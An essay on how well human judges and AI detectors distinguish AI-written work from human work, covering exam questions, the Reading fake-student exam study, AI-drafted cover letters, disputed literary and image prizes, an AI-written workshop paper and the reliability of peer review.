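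Any margin is open to argument, so *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own processing, instead gives the tightest margin its data support. That margin is about 2.5 points for the game theory answers and about 13 points for the single judge's answers.

Research on exam questions shows why it matters whether judges are missing a difference or there is none. In *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions*, Linde, Fichter and colleagues (2026) gave 82 medical students and 46 physicians a mock exam with 24 questions by experts and 24 by GPT-4o. The participants could not tell which were which. On average they answered 65% of the human questions and 67% of the AI ones correctly. This difference was not significant, so the researchers reported "psychometric parity".

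The 90% interval for that difference, however, runs from AI questions being about 8 percentage points harder to about 13 points easier. An exam 13 points easier would pass many more students. Linde and colleagues had calculated how many participants they needed, but their test compared questions, and there were only 24 of each kind. They had also predicted no significant difference, which is easier to confirm with a small study. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, the AI questions were easier than the human ones by a large and statistically significant amount.

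A proper equivalence test can give mixed results. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) had AI judges compare AI-written questions with real ones from the SAT, an American college admission test, on many criteria. It counted a criterion as equivalent if the average difference was reliably below 0.2 standard deviations. Many passed, but ten failed under every condition. A margin of 0.1 would have needed impractically large samples.

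Equivalence is the right goal for an exam board replacing some of its questions, because the new ones must be neither harder nor easier than the old. But a hospital considering a new way of writing patient leaflets only needs the new ones to be no worse, which calls for a *non-inferiority* test. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether an AI model can stand in for human annotators. In its simulations with a model that was better than the humans, the model passed the non-inferiority test 98.4% of the time and the equivalence test 3.0% of the time.

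### Indistinguishable to whom?

*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) borrows a definition from cryptography, in which two sources are indistinguishable to a particular judge if that judge cannot beat chance by more than a small stated amount. Another judge may still be able to tell them apart. *Pseudointelligence* (2023) gives the example of a coin toss, which is random to someone who only watches the coin but not to someone with sensors and a computer fast enough to calculate how it will land.

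In the study by Liu and colleagues, human reviewers often misjudged whether physics proposals came from AI or people, while the two stronger AI models made no mistakes on the same proposals. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised all of the human proposals but only 67% of the AI ones. Human judges also differed in ability. The frequent AI users tested by Russell and colleagues easily recognised articles that infrequent users had failed to recognise.

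The result also depends on how long judges look and what they see. In the game theory study, the median time per problem was 30 seconds, which is enough to read a problem but hardly enough to solve it and notice whether its parts fit together. Judges who took longer were not more accurate, but nobody had asked them to work through the problems. The judges also weren't told which of their answers were right, whereas the classifier learned from labelled examples.

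When judges cannot tell two sources apart, the result is therefore more convincing if the same judges can catch an obvious difference. In *WitnessGym*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent insert bugs into real software, then asked two AI models, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to tell the inserted bugs from historical ones. Shown 700 pairs, the models picked the historical bug 51.6% and 52.1% of the time, and both 90% intervals fell within the researchers' preset margin of 45% to 55%. As a check, the researchers added clumsy code or comments to the inserted bugs in 100 pairs, and accuracy rose to 92.0% and 84.5%. The models could therefore do the task, but the ordinary inserted bugs gave them few clues.

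When GPT-5.6-Terra judged bugs one at a time, its accuracy was 51.7%, with a 90% interval of 50.1% to 53.4%. That is slightly better than chance, but the difference is too small to matter under the chosen margin. Qi and colleagues point out that this does not show the inserted and historical bugs to be equivalent as groups.

### Hard to tell apart but not equally correct

Two medication charts can differ only in the position of a decimal point, and that difference can kill the patient. A judge can't tell from the misplaced point whether a person or an AI system wrote the chart, because both make such mistakes.

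Errors can be much more common in AI work and still be a poor guide to origin. Suppose that half of the works come from AI, and a judge spots every error and says "AI" whenever there is one. The judge's accuracy is then

50% + (error rate of AI works − error rate of human works) / 2

If 12% of the AI works and 4% of the human works contain an error, this judge is right only 54% of the time. With enough data, that result would pass an equivalence test with a five-point margin, even though the AI works are three times as likely to contain an error. Testing whether AI work is as correct as human work requires comparing the error rates directly.

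*AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* compared the two kinds of question for an emergency medicine exam. Expert reviewers found factual errors in 6% of the AI questions and 4% of the human ones. A judge who used only those errors to tell them apart would be right about 51% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. More of the AI questions were at the wrong level of difficulty (14% against 1%), while the human questions had more spelling and grammar mistakes.

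The difference can also favour the AI work. In *Can AI Write MCQs?*, nurse educators correctly identified the origin of exam questions 51.4% of the time, yet rated the AI questions slightly higher for the level of thinking they required and the relevance of their scenarios. Judges can therefore respond to a difference without connecting it to origin. The AI questions had already been refined and screened, so the ratings don't show what ChatGPT would produce unaided.

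### Many acceptable questions can make a different exam

A professor short of time might use an exam written entirely by an AI system after finding nothing wrong with any of the questions. Golub et al. suggest that no student or colleague could tell, since their judges did no better than chance on 40 problems. But those judges classified problems one at a time from a mixture of human and AI work. When a whole exam comes from one source, weak clues add up across the problems. If the classifier labels about 70% of single problems correctly and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote over ten problems from the same source is correct about 90% of the time (with ties settled by a coin toss).

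Some differences exist only across a whole set of work. In the emergency medicine study, 14% of the AI questions were duplicates, compared with 7% of the human ones, and a reviewer who reads one question at a time can't see that. The AI questions also tested recall and basic understanding more often, and application and analysis less often. A single recall question is fine, but an exam with too many of them rewards memorising the textbook more than being able to apply it.

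Small shifts in difficulty add up in the same way. In *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, Isley, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) tested AI-written exams in 71 college classes and compared them with expert-written questions from a standardised statistics exam in 20 others. They describe the AI questions as on par with the experts', but the AI questions were somewhat easier on average, even though an AI judge had picked the ten hardest of at least 20 candidates for most exams. They were also somewhat better at separating strong students from weak ones. The comparison covers different subjects, so part of the difference in difficulty may not be due to AI. If AI does make questions slightly easier, more students would pass even though no single question would look too easy.

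It is not clear whether such shifts do harm. Golub and colleagues measured whether the problems differed, not whether students learned less from them. They are also concerned because people learn a trade partly from the work around them. After a few years, a new lecturer who looks through old exams to learn what makes a good question may be reading mostly questions written by AI.

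## What does a mark or a prize say about the person who submitted the work?

An exam question only has to be good, whoever wrote it, but a university uses a student's answer to decide what the student knows. Prizes often work this way too. The Commonwealth Short Story Prize, for instance, aims to support new writers, so its jury chooses a person as well as a story. If that person didn't do the work, the examiner or jury can judge the text correctly and still be wrong about the person who submitted it.

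### Invented students at Reading

In the summer of 2023, researchers at the University of Reading tested whether their colleagues would notice AI work in real exams (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024, *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*). The university set up accounts for 33 invented students, and the researchers used them to submit 63 exams written by GPT-4 alongside 1,134 from real students. The exams came from five modules of a psychology degree. Students took them at home, with two and a half hours for four short answers or eight hours for a 1,500-word essay.

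The researchers made little effort to disguise GPT-4's answers. They used a standard prompt, discarded none of the answers and changed almost nothing except to delete reference lists. The markers didn't know about the test, but they had guidance to watch for answers that seemed "too good to be true", and they already talked about ChatGPT regularly.

The markers flagged 4 of the 63 AI exams, so 94% went undetected, and only two of the flags mentioned AI. They may have missed so many partly because nobody had asked them to look for AI use. But a marker as suspicious as the lecturers Fiedler and Döpke tested would accuse more than a third of the honest students.

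The AI exams also scored higher than the real students' exams, on average by about half a grade boundary, or roughly five marks out of 100. Only 16% of the real exams scored above the median AI mark in the same module. When the researchers drew random groups of real students, each as large as the AI group in the same module, the AI group had the higher median 83.4% of the time overall. The rate was almost 100% in four modules but 19% in the fifth, the only final-year module.

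Scarfe and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 struggled with more abstract reasoning, but they had only three AI essays in the relevant module and draw only cautious conclusions from them. Some of the real students had probably used AI too, which also weakens the comparison. If AI raised their marks, GPT-4's lead over unaided students was larger than reported.

GPT-4 is now an old model, so the Reading figures can't be treated as current. Later evidence suggests that the problem has spread from essays written entirely by AI to ordinary editing. Park (2026), in *Creative Writing and AI*, describes judging a 2024 student contest at the University of California, Santa Barbara, that accepted stories by people, by AI or by both. Three judges read 41 entries without knowing how the students had made them. All four AI-only stories finished in the middle of the ranking, including one that had taken a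 novice writer less than an hour. The judges all felt certain that another story relied heavily on AI, but a student had spent 15 to 30 hours writing it without AI.

A middling story is worse than what the best writers in a class produce but much better than what the worst produce. Park has since noticed that essays from the weakest third of students have become much better, and thinks these students are editing with AI rather than submitting entire pieces written by it. This is one teacher's impression, with no comparison group. If Park is right, the gap between strong and weak students' marks has narrowed for reasons that may have little to do with what the weaker students have learned.

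### How much a top mark proves

A hypothetical class of 1,000 students, 200 of whom have mastered the course, shows how quickly a top mark can stop being good evidence of mastery. Without AI, 80% of the students who have mastered the course get a top mark, as do 10% of the others. That makes 160 students who have mastered it and 80 who haven't, so 67% of the students with top marks (160 of 240) have mastered the course.

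Now suppose that half of each group submit AI work instead, which earns a top mark with probability 0.7 whoever hands it in. The numbers of top marks become:

mastered: 100 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.7 = 150

others: 400 × 0.1 + 400 × 0.7 = 320

The probability that a student with a top mark has mastered the subject is now 150/470, or 32%. If everyone submits AI work, it falls to 20%, the same probability the university could have given before the exam, so the mark provides no evidence about mastery.

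| Who submits AI work | Top marks among the 200 who have mastered the course | Top marks among the 800 others | Share of top marks that go with mastery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| Half of those who have mastered it | 150 | 80 | 65% |
| Half of the others | 160 | 320 | 33% |
| Half of both groups | 150 | 320 | 32% |
| Everyone | 140 | 560 | 20% |

Nearly all of the damage comes from students who haven't mastered the course. They outnumber those who have, and AI raises their chance of a top mark sevenfold, while slightly lowering the chance for students who have mastered it. On this measure, able students who use AI to save time therefore do little to make a university's marks less meaningful.

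Lower marks lose their meaning too. Without AI, only 5% of the students who miss a top mark have mastered the course (40 of 760). If everyone submits AI work, 20% have (60 of 300), so an employer who rejects students without a top mark is wrong four times as often.

Catching a small share of AI work barely improves top marks as evidence of mastery. If half of each group uses AI and markers void 6% of the AI work, the rate at which markers flagged it at Reading, the share of top marks that go to students who have mastered the material rises only from 31.9% to 32.5%. If markers catch 90% of the AI work without flagging any honest students, the share recovers to 56%.

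It is probably too pessimistic to assume that AI work earns the same marks for everyone, since someone who knows the subject can spot an AI system's mistakes and ask it better questions. But suppose everyone used AI, and the work earned top marks with probability 0.9 for students who have mastered the course and 0.6 for the rest. Even then, a student with a top mark would have only a 27% chance of having mastered the course.

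### Cover letters after a writing tool arrived

There is data from hiring on a similar loss. A cover letter tailored to a job advert took time to write, so employers could treat it as a sign that the applicant had read the advert and was suited to the work. On 19 April 2023 Freelancer.com, a large platform for short-term remote jobs, introduced a tool that wrote such a letter with one click. Only workers on the more expensive memberships could use it, and employers could not see who had used it.

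In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) analysed about 5.8 million applications for 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, submitted from three months before the launch to five months after it. They measured how closely each letter's wording matched the advert, giving more weight to distinctive words. Before the launch, better-tailored letters won more callbacks, even among letters by the same worker.

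After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and the correlation between tailoring and job offers became negative. Employers reacted within the first month, and those who had recently hired for similar work reacted more strongly, perhaps because they knew the usual applicants and noticed the change. Workers who still spent an hour writing a careful letter without the tool also got less credit for it, because employers couldn't distinguish it from one generated with the tool.

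The mechanism is much the same as in the invented class. Workers who had tailored their letters least gained the most from the tool, so the differences between applicants shrank. Employers relied more on evidence that was harder to fake. The correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores, which the platform calculates from past reviews, rose by 22%.

Other AI tools may have caused some of the change, since GPT-4 had come out a month before the launch. But Cui and colleagues note that Galdin and Silbert found a similar decline on the same platform, using a language model to judge how well letters fitted adverts. Cui and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cowgill and colleagues in which generative AI made applicants harder to screen accurately.

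The employers may not have suffered much. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or pay, though they call this preliminary. Employers with access to years of reviews could do without a tailored letter, which was only one clue among several, but a university may have only the essay to judge a student by.

AI-assisted letters still revealed a little about the person. Most workers sent the tool's draft almost unchanged, but those who had written well before the tool existed spent longer editing. Longer editing went with more job offers, even among letters by the same worker. An increase of one standard deviation in editing time came with a 0.29 percentage point rise in the offer rate, which is about two thirds of the average rate for AI-assisted letters. The extra editing may have improved the letters, or workers may have spent longer on letters for jobs they were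 likely to get anyway.

### Polish was for sale before AI

One reply is that polished prose was never a fair test of the person. Families with money could hire tutors, editors and admissions consultants, and readers gave the applicant the credit. AI offers similar help to people who could never afford to hire anyone. *The serpent in the code*, a Global Voices essay on AI and Caribbean writing, asks whether Amos Tutuola, the Nigerian author whose unconventional English became famous in the 1950s, would use AI today if he felt it levelled the playing field. Jarrel de Matas, a humanities scholar interviewed for the essay, says AI can help people get past language barriers.

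Evidence from hiring gives this reply some support. The weakest letter writers on Freelancer.com gained the most. Cui and colleagues also cite a study by Wiles, Munyikwa and colleagues in which writing assistance that did not use generative AI improved workers' chances of being hired without making employers less satisfied. The clumsy sentences it removed had apparently been of little help to employers in judging who would do the job well.

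The reply is strongest where the judge doesn't need to assess polish. If a student knows a lot about the First World War but writes in a second language, correcting the grammar makes the mark a better guide to how much history the student knows. The reply is much weaker where AI supplies the argument as well as the grammar. De Matas has also judged medical residents who presented their case reports in person, and found that some of the presentations were not as good as the written versions.

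The number of students who get help also matters. In the class of 1,000, suppose that 5% of the 800 students who haven't mastered the course buy essays as good as the AI ones. The probability that a student with a top mark has mastered the course then falls from 67% to 61%. If half of the 800 can get the same help for free, it falls to 33%. Access to help can become fairer while employers learn much less from every student's mark.

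Whatever replaces polished writing as evidence may also be unfair. Reputation scores favour workers who already have a record, and Cui and colleagues warn that newcomers may find it harder to get started. Admissions offices could also have to decide whether to keep relying on personal statements, since readers' ability to recognise AI statements ranges from barely better than chance to nearly perfect. An office that gives up on the statement might rely more on references or the name of the applicant's school, which money can also influence.

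### The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize

Literary prizes have had to deal with these problems in public. The Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which received 7,806 entries in 2026, pays £2,500 to each of five regional winners and £5,000 to the overall winner. Readers assess the stories without knowing who wrote them, and a chair and five judges then choose from a longlist of 200.

In May the jury named "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, the Caribbean winner. In the story, a poor farmer plots to kill his young wife by tricking her into falling down a well. Sharma Taylor, the judge for the region, called the language "sublime" and praised its sharp sensory detail and restraint, according to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize*.

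The literary magazine *Granta* published the winning stories, and readers soon raised doubts. Scroll.in reported that the writer and researcher Nabeel S Qureshi picked out passages he considered typical of ChatGPT. According to Compact's *The AI Serpent in the Literary Grove*, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business professor who writes about AI, ran Nazir's story through the commercial AI detector Pangram, which classified all of it as AI-generated. A Pangram researcher then said that three of the five regional winners appeared to be partly or wholly the work of AI, but that no stories from before 2025 did. *Granta* asked the AI model Claude about Nazir's story, and Claude's response was that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human".

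Many readers relied on style, especially the frequent dashes and phrases like "not this, but that". The Global Voices essay counts about 28 dashes in 3,385 words, or one every 120 words, and asks how many it would take to prove anything. Many people wrote this way before chatbots existed.

Nazir denied the allegations and said the story was his own work. He said it grew out of his childhood in rural Trinidad, where he walked to school past rum shops full of cane workers. He argued that detectors wrongly flag highly polished human prose. He also told the *Observer*, a British newspaper, that chronic health conditions prevent him from typing at a desk, so he dictates his work and does little editing by keyboard. The other two accused authors also denied the allegations.

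The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, did not use AI checkers before naming the winners, according to ThePrint's *Did an AI-written story win the Commonwealth Prize?* It said at first that without a reliable way to detect AI, the prize had to "operate on the principle of trust". It then spent a month reviewing the winning stories. Farook (2026), writing for the foundation in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, says the review did not use detectors either, because of concerns about ownership and consent for unpublished work, and because detectors cannot settle the matter on their own.

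Instead, the foundation spoke in detail with all five regional winners about how they had written their stories. It also examined working drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, consulted the judges, and concluded that the winners had not used AI to write the stories. Before the final award, *Granta* decided to end its publishing partnerships with outside organisations. On 30 June the foundation named Nazir the overall winner, according to Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026). The foundation stands by its decision but has postponed the next prize until January 2027 to review its rules, according to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize* page.

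The foundation had better evidence than its critics about how the stories were written, because it saw the drafts and spoke to the authors. But its statement doesn't describe what the drafts contained, so outsiders can't judge how strong that evidence is or why the detector flagged three of the five winners. An accurate detector would be very unlikely to flag that many wrongly if its mistakes were random. They might not be random, though, because one jury chose all five stories and may have favoured a style that the detector mistakes for AI writing. No public evidence establishes that Nazir used AI.

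### A second prize and a fuller review

A similar dispute broke out in October over the Caine Prize for African Writing. An article in *The Atlantic* suggested that AI had written "The Blue Fighter", the winning story by the Zimbabwean author Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that Pangram had flagged all of it except an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI and said the story drew on his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic turmoil.

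The organisers published more about their review than the Commonwealth Foundation had. According to the Caine Prize's *Press* page, an independent digital forensics investigator analysed the metadata of the author's drafts. There were four Word documents, representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing, and correspondence with the poet whose work inspired the story. The review found no evidence that AI had produced the story, and the award stood.

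*The Atlantic* defended its article by noting that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners as human. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize, sees racism in the suspicion that Black writers have faced. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) notes that a 2023 study found many detectors biased against non-native writers of English, but that most studies of Pangram have found no such false positives. Even an unbiased detector can harm some writers more than others if people run it mostly on those writers' work.

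Although the review cleared Kundizeza, he told NPR that some people still side with the detector. The award therefore does less for his reputation than it did for earlier winners'. Suspicion can also make school marks understate a pupil's ability. In the Global Voices essay, a Trinidadian pupil whose school runs coursework through an AI checker says she has to add deliberate mistakes to avoid being accused, and then loses marks for them.

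A writer's working files do not always clear the writer or settle a dispute. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists the case of the Haitian-Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien, whose publisher dropped him after an external review reportedly found signs of AI in the metadata of his working documents. The publisher said it still didn't know how much AI he had used, and Orélien had denied that AI generated any sentence of the novel.

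### Two image contests where organisers acted

In two image contests, outsiders found more concrete evidence. A photograph of three sanitation workers laughing on a bench won first prize in a public contest in Hohhot, in northern China. An internet user noticed that the writing on two of the workers' vests was gibberish. The local arts federation that ran the contest then confirmed the picture was AI-generated and revoked the prize, according to Global Times' *First-prize winner in city photography contest disqualified* (2026). The federation also suspended the contest and admitted that its oversight and judging standards had fallen short.

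The other contest was Small World in Motion, which the camera maker Nikon runs for films taken through a microscope. The 2026 winner showed cilia, the tiny hairs that line the airways, beating in a child with a rare lung disease. Researchers objected that the cells had abnormal shapes and sizes, and that structures appeared from nowhere and vanished. A doctoral student noticed what looked like an AI generator's watermark in the source image, and two former judges also raised concerns.

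The entrant said he had used AI only to bring out features in real microscope images, not to generate the film, the cilia or their movement. TechSpot's *Nikon photography contest winner loses title* (2026) reported that Nikon investigated, found he had broken the rules and withdrew the prize. Some scientists said he could have removed the doubts by sharing the raw footage.

In both cases, the people who first spotted the problem compared the picture with something they knew about the world, such as how Chinese characters look or how cells behave. They didn't need to know what AI images generally look like. Readers of a short story can rarely make such a comparison, because a story about an imaginary farmer can't get the facts of his life wrong. They have to rely on clues of style, which can also appear in human writing.

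Origin also matters more directly to the value of a photograph or film than to that of a story, whose sentences stay the same whoever wrote them. A jury that rewards a picture of workers resting assumes that those workers existed, and a film of diseased cilia has scientific interest only if the cilia moved like that. If AI made up the scene, the judges were wrong about the work as well as its author.

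### Misjudging merit and failing to enforce a rule

Critics accused the Commonwealth jury of letting AI work through and of choosing a bad story. The first would mean that the prize had failed to enforce its rule on authorship, while the second would be a mistake about merit, whoever wrote the story. The Booker Prize winner Marlon James asked readers to forget about AI and consider the line "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink". Kevin Jared Hosein, who won the Caribbean prize in 2015, found that the story's metaphors served neither the characters nor the plot.

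The foundation's review deals only with the first complaint. Drafts and timestamps can show that a person wrote a story, but not that it deserved to win. The second complaint is the kind of disagreement among experts that literary prizes have always had, and it would remain even if everyone accepted that Nazir wrote every word.

The two complaints can still overlap. The critic Lina Abushouk, whose article the Global Voices essay quotes, argues that the expected features of "authentic" postcolonial fiction have become so fixed that a language model can reproduce them convincingly. On this view, judges who reward the formula are misjudging merit even if every entrant is honest, and AI only makes the problem easier to see. Her argument doesn't depend on whether Nazir used AI, since human writers can follow the formula too.

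It is unfair to blame a jury for missing AI work if its only task was to choose the best story. Judges who read entries without names can't look at drafts or question the author, so somebody else has to enforce the rule against AI work. The markers at Reading were in a similar position. GPT-4's answers may well have deserved their marks. The university's failure was awarding those marks to people who did not exist.

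Sometimes a contest has no rule against using AI. Yu describes a web novel that won both the grand prize and the readers' choice award in a 2025 contest run by the Japanese publisher AlphaPolis. The novel's author said AI had produced a large majority of the text. AlphaPolis cancelled the printed edition and changed its rules, but the judges and readers had apparently liked what they read.

Japan's Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award, for short stories, avoids the problem of enforcement by admitting AI-assisted work. In 2026 it received 2,107 entries, and the organisers counted 491 (23%) as partly made with AI. According to Yu, three of the four winners in the general division had used AI somewhere in the process. If AI use did not affect a story's chances, the probability of at least three of the four winners coming from that 23% would be about 4%. But four winners are too few to say that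 AI helped, and the 491 may include entries from other divisions.

"Used AI" also covers very different amounts of help. The grand prize winner apparently used it only to invent the name of a fictional disease, so the prize is still good evidence of that person's writing. Another winner let ChatGPT produce the initial material, then corrected its confused pronouns and broken logic and changed the ending. A third described the work as closer to "choosing" than "writing", so the award is probably better evidence of that winner's taste than of their prose.

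## What does passing expert review say about a scientific result?

Unlike a story, a scientific paper is worth little if it is wrong, whoever wrote it. Journals and conferences rely on peer review to keep such papers out, and other scientists take acceptance as a reason to believe the result. In 2025 a group of researchers also used peer review to test an AI system.

### An AI-written paper at a workshop

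The Tokyo company Sakana AI built the system, called The AI Scientist, with researchers at several universities. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Language models propose research ideas and discard those that look too much like published work. They write code and run experiments in several stages, carrying the best version forward from each. The system then plots the results and fills in a blank conference paper section by section, searching a database for work to cite.

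With the organisers' consent, the researchers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at the ICLR conference that welcomes negative results. Reviewers read 43 papers, knowing that some came from AI but not which ones. One of the three, which reported that a new training method had failed to help neural networks generalise, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual acceptance threshold and in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell short. The researchers then withdrew the successful paper, as they had planned to do whatever the outcome.

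The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the AI-generated paper. But Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers never carried out the final step, a meta-review, and could in theory still have rejected it.

The workshop was also less selective than the main conference, accepting 70% of submissions compared with 32%. If three ordinary papers each had an independent 70% chance of acceptance, at least one would get in 97% of the time, and at least two 78% of the time. One acceptance out of three is therefore a little worse than an ordinary author could expect, although three papers are too few to show that the system was below average. The researchers reviewed the papers themselves and concluded that none was good enough for the main conference.

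People also helped the system by choosing what to submit. They picked the most promising results at each stage, then selected papers whose ideas suited the workshop, whose code ran and did what the paper described, and whose formatting was correct. Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers along with many others, at a higher total cost, but somebody would still have had to find the good ones. Knowing which results are worth writing up is a large part of research, and people did much of that here. The scores are decent evidence that one paper met the workshop's standard, but much weaker evidence that the system could do a researcher's job.

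The test is also weak evidence about current AI systems. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) note in *TheoPhysEval* that agents have since solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem. But most research still goes through human referees, so it matters how much their approval was worth before AI began writing papers.

### Two committees, two lists of papers

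In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, two committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers they both reviewed. The experiment left open whether reviewing would become less consistent as the conference grew. By 2021 the conference received more than five times as many submissions, and its chairs ran the experiment again. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 882 papers, each sent to two separate committees that did not know about each other.

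The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%, compared with 35% expected by chance. Kappa is about 0.34, almost the same as in 2014. The 23% figure counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the disagreement rate is 26.6%, closer to the 2014 rate of 25.9%.

The result looks worse when only accepted papers are counted. As in 2014, about half of the papers that one committee accepted (50.6%) were rejected by the other. A paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other. That chance matters more for AI systems, which can easily write ten spare papers, than for research groups, few of which have that many. If one committee would reject all ten and each had an independent 14.9% chance elsewhere, at least one would be accepted about 80% of the time.

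Being more selective would not have made the two committees agree more. They chose 29 and 25 papers for talks or other special recognition, and only three papers were on both lists. The best submissions probably differ too little in quality for a few reviewers to rank them, so the outcome depends more on taste and luck.

Much of the disagreement may have had causes other than errors. When the chairs surveyed authors, co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better. Some papers were also borderline, and the disagreement rate falls to 16% if a borderline verdict counts as agreeing with the verdict next to it.

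The experiment provides a little evidence about correctness. The conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. The chairs rejected four papers for this reason after one committee had recommended them. In two other cases, the committees could not agree on whether a flaw was fatal, and both papers were eventually accepted. Known fatal flaws therefore explain only a few of the 203 split decisions. The experiment could not detect errors that both committees missed.

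Later citations offer another check on the reviewers' judgment, though they measure influence more than correctness. Cortes and Lawrence found almost no correlation (0.05) between the 2014 reviewers' scores and citations among 414 accepted papers. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, higher scores did go with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones. Part of the difference between the two groups may be statistical, because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which tends to weaken any correlation.

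### Errors planted in medical papers

To find out how many errors referees miss, researchers need papers whose errors they already know. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) used such papers to test 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, the researchers took three papers that a journal had already accepted and added nine major and five minor errors. Between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper, and on average they found 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors. Schroter and colleagues also tested whether training helped, but the average never rose much above a third of the major errors.

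If three referees work independently and each has a 30% chance of spotting a particular major error, all three miss it 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If a paper has nine such errors, the three referees together catch all of them only about 2% of the time. In practice, some errors are harder to see than others, and referees with similar training tend to miss the same ones, so a third referee probably adds less than in this calculation.

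These figures may understate how well referees do their actual job. A reviewer who finds two serious errors has enough reason to recommend rejection and may stop looking. Most manuscripts also don't contain nine major errors. But the 34% figure is a problem even for a paper with only one major error, because referees who miss it have no other reason to reject the paper.

*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, a study of 119 real manuscripts reporting randomised trials, suggests that referees miss some problems because nobody asks them to look. Two experienced reviewers decided whether each manuscript properly reported nine things, such as any switch of the main outcome partway through the trial. The journals' usual peer review got an average of 5.03 of the nine right, compared with the 4.5 expected from tossing a coin. Early-career researchers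 who had never reviewed a trial, but who had an online checklist and a training module, got 6.39. A paper can report everything properly and still be wrong, so the checklist covers only part of what a referee should check.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

A research proposal gives a reviewer even less to check than a finished paper, because nobody has done the work yet. The four physicists in the study by Liu and colleagues gave human and AI plans almost the same average score, but no one had carried out those plans. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested what happens when people carry out such plans.

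In an earlier study, the same group asked 49 researchers for ideas about how to get better results from language models, and had a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate others. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from rated the AI ones higher, especially for novelty.

For the new study, 43 researchers each picked topics they knew and received one idea at random, without learning where it came from. AI had produced 24 of the ideas and humans 19. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the method itself. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper about it. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews using a form much like the first one.

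| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas began ahead of the human ideas on all four measures but ended behind. Their overall score fell by 1.98 points, compared with 0.63 for the human ideas, and their scores fell by significantly more on every measure. It is safer to conclude that the AI ideas lost their lead than that they ended up worse. The final gap is statistically significant on most measures if all 181 reviews count as independent, but each project had four or five reviews, which are likely to resemble one another. When each project counts once, none of the final differences is significant.

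The main reason seems to be that the first reviewers had to guess whether a method would work, and often gave it the benefit of the doubt. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". The second group could see whether the method had improved anything. One AI idea turned out to be little better than simply asking the model to be empathetic. With experimental results to look at, the second group also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods and high computing costs, which the first had almost entirely overlooked.

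Some AI ideas also included work that was too expensive to do. Six of the 24 required human raters, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers who carried them out used automatic ratings instead. None of the human ideas had this problem. One of the first reviewers had said that using native speakers could be a major contribution of the paper. But leaving out these six projects did not change the result, so they explain only a little of the fall.

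Poorer execution is another possible explanation. People working on AI ideas spent 94 hours on average, compared with 113 for those working on human ideas. But reviewers gave both groups nearly the same marks for code quality and for following the original plan.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and all the ideas were about prompting language models, so a current system might show a smaller gap or none. The weakness of the first ratings is harder to dismiss. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the AI ideas that most excited the first reviewers tended to excite the second group less. The second group knew more, and since neither group knew which ideas came from AI, bias against AI can't explain the change.

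### When the experts' answer is wrong

Experts can also reject AI work that is correct. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. The answers were easy to verify and hard to guess, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. One problem requires redoing a published calculation about black strings, which are relatives of black holes, in four dimensions instead of five. One of the original authors took about a day to do this.

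GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of less than $3. At first it appeared to have failed several more, but Chandra and colleagues looked again and consulted the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with Astra's. No AI system solved the one remaining problem, whose solution depended partly on a play on the wording of the question.

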